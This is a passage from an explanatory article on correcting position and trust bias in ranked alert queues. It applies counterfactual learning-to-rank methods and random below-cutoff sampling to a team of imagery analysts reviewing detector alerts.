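| Correction | Estimate from rank 1 | Estimate from rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 16% |
| Divide by examination probability | 49.5% | 32% |
| Also apply the 2019 trust discount | 38% | 30% |
| Subtract false confirmations, then divide | 30% | 30% |

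The third row uses the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which multiplies each confirmation by an estimate of how likely it is to be correct. The last row uses the kind of correction proposed in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020):

estimated chance of being real = (confirmation rate − e × b) ÷ (e × (a − b))

Here e is the examination probability, and a and b are the earlier rates at which analysts confirm the real and false alerts they examine. At rank 1, this gives (0.495 − 0.30) ÷ 0.65 = 0.30.

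The correction must use subtraction because analysts confirm a false alert 30% of the time when it is at rank 1. Subtracting 30% brings the estimate for that alert to zero. Multiplication could do this only with a factor of zero, which would also reduce the estimate for every real alert to zero.

Finding a and b is difficult. *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) shows that the correction remains biased when these values are inaccurate. If the team thought b was 0.20 at rank 1 instead of 0.30, its estimate would be 39%. Agarwal and colleagues note that swaps alone can't supply a and b. If analysts confirm 12% of alerts at one rank and 6% at another, they may be accepting false alerts at the first or missing real ones at the second. To find out which, the team can place alerts with known answers at both ranks.

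### Recent methods

Many companies now estimate relevance and position effects together with two neural networks. One network scores an item's content, the other its position, and the model adds the scores to predict a click. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) works out when such a model can separate the two effects.

If each alert only ever appears at one rank, the model can't separate the quality of the alerts from the attention analysts pay them. A drop in confirmations from 12% to 6% could mean that alerts at the lower rank are worse or that analysts pay them less attention, and both explanations fit the data equally well. Swapping alerts between ranks solves this, and the swaps don't have to cover every pair of ranks. Swaps between ranks 5 and 50 and between ranks 50 and 200 are enough to compare all three. Swaps aren't needed if similar alerts already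 appear at different ranks, as when a lone truck ranks fifth on a quiet night and fiftieth on a busy one.

Another weakness of earlier methods is that they usually give a single figure for each propensity, with no indication of how reliable it is. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, instead estimate a spread of plausible values for the effect of each position and the relevance of each item. They acknowledge that, in theory, their training method could shrink the spread to a single point whatever the true uncertainty, so the spread is only an approximate guide. It could still help a team avoid giving a rank triple weight on the basis of a dozen swaps.

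### The limit of weighting

All these corrections need at least some confirmations. If analysts never open alerts at rank 600, there are no confirmations there to multiply, and the propensity is zero, so the formula would require dividing by zero. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) uses one formula for skipping, trust bias and cutoffs. In that formula, an item below the cutoff has zero chance of a click whether or not it is relevant.

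Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings*, studied lists that show only the first few results. They varied the list at random so that every relevant item sometimes appeared, and weighted each click by the item's overall chance of being examined. In their experiments, a model that learned from five visible results at a time did as well as one that learned from full lists.

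The same calculation can also correct for uneven staffing. In the earlier example, absences keep the team from reaching ranks 289 to 432 on one shift in five, so each confirmation there should count as 1.25. This is valid only if staffing is unrelated to what is in the queue. If analysts are absent more often on holidays, when there is also less traffic, the shifts aren't comparable. The team also never gets past rank 432, so the calculation can't estimate what is at lower ranks.

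A statistical model can estimate what the unseen part of a queue contains. Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) adapted Heckman's two-stage correction, a method from economics, to identify relevant documents that users never saw. The method first models which items get seen, then uses the result to adjust the estimate of relevance. Its estimates for unseen items depend on the model's assumptions, and a team can't check those estimates without opening some of the items.

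### Retraining on reviewed alerts

The gap below the cutoff can grow when a team retrains its detector on its analysts' verdicts. In the shift report, analysts opened 156 alerts for vehicles in the open and none for vehicles under trees. After 30 such shifts, the team would have 4,680 reviewed examples of vehicles in the open to train on and none of vehicles under trees. The retrained detector would probably get better at recognising vehicles in the open and rank real ones higher. Vehicles under trees would stay below the cutoff and produce no new examples for the next round of training.

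Using one code for unopened and dismissed alerts would make this much worse. The detector would receive 3,600 alerts for vehicles under trees, all labelled false, including every real one, and would learn to score such alerts even lower.

Good rankings can cause problems too. Hager and colleagues describe studies in which models trained on clicks from better search rankings performed worse than those trained on clicks from weaker ones. A good ranking nearly always puts the best items at the top, which makes it hard to separate the effects of quality and position. Hager and colleagues found that this does no harm if the model describes user behaviour perfectly and there is enough overlap between ranks. If the model is slightly wrong, as real models are, a strong ranking can amplify its errors. The researchers propose a weighting to reduce the effect, but it can't create examples of alerts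 that nobody opened.

### What a random 5% of capacity finds

A team can get those examples by opening some low-ranked alerts at random. In the example, 5% of review capacity is about 22 alerts per shift, or 88 minutes of one analyst's time. The software would draw these 22 at random from the 768 alerts that the team would otherwise leave unopened. Each of the 768 then has a 2.9% chance of review instead of zero, and each real alert found represents about 35 real alerts in that group.

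About 11 of the 768 alerts are real, so the sample includes one roughly every three shifts and none on 73% of shifts. A single shift gives a very imprecise estimate, since finding no real alerts among 22 is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 100 missed real alerts. The estimate improves with more shifts.

| Shifts | Random alerts opened | Real alerts found, on average | 95% range for real alerts missed per shift |
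|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 220 | 3 | 2 to 31 |
| 32 | 704 | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| 80 | 1,760 | 25 | 7 to 16 |
| 320 | 7,040 | 100 | 9 to 13 |

At two shifts a day, the team would know after 16 days whether it was missing a handful of real alerts per shift or dozens. After 40 days, it could estimate recall at depth 432 as between about 75% and 88%, which is probably precise enough to decide whether to hire. The ranges would be wider if real alerts came in groups, such as convoys. If the detector or the area under watch changed halfway through, the estimate would mix two situations.

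Reviewers should not see the rank or score of these alerts, and the software should mix them in with ordinary ones. Otherwise reviewers may expect these alerts to be false and dismiss them. If reviewers recognised only 70% of the real alerts, the team would estimate that it missed about eight per shift instead of 11. A second person checking part of the sample would help measure this error.

The team can sample some groups more heavily than others. For example, it could take six of the 22 alerts from the 120 vehicles under trees and 16 from the other 648. Each real alert found in the first group would then count as 20, and each one in the second as about 40. Places already reserved for low-priority alerts can also serve as a sample if the software fills them at random and records each alert's chance of selection. The team may find more real alerts by picking the ones that look most interesting,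 but it can't use those picks to estimate how many remain.

The team could instead review one shift's entire queue. Opening all 768 remaining alerts would take about 51 hours of analysts' time, the same as 35 shifts of random review, and would find about the same number of real alerts. It would quickly show exactly what the team missed, but only for that shift, whereas random review covers different days, weather and staffing.

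### The cost of opening weak alerts

The main objection to random review is that an overloaded team should not spend time on alerts that are very unlikely to be real. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel make a similar point about search, where randomising results usually makes them worse during the experiment.

In the example, the team makes room for the random alerts by skipping the last 22 it would have opened, about 3% of which are real. It loses 0.66 real alerts per shift that way and finds 0.32 in the random sample. The net loss is small, about one real alert every three shifts, or 0.7% of the real alerts the team reaches. It could still matter a great deal if the missed alert showed a missile launcher, so random alerts should never replace high-priority ones.

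Randomly sampling alerts below the cutoff lets the team notice when the detector starts to fail. Suppose an adversary finds a camouflage that lowers scores, and the number of real alerts below the cutoff rises from 11 to 44 per shift. If the new ones are in addition to the usual alerts, the rest of the shift report hardly changes, but over ten shifts the random sample finds about 13 real alerts instead of three.

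The objection is much stronger when nobody will act on the result. If the team can't hire, retrain the detector or change the sorting rule, the 88 minutes would be better spent reviewing alerts at the cutoff. A team could also sample less, but with 1% of capacity, or about four alerts a shift, it would take nearly three months to find ten real alerts instead of 16 days.
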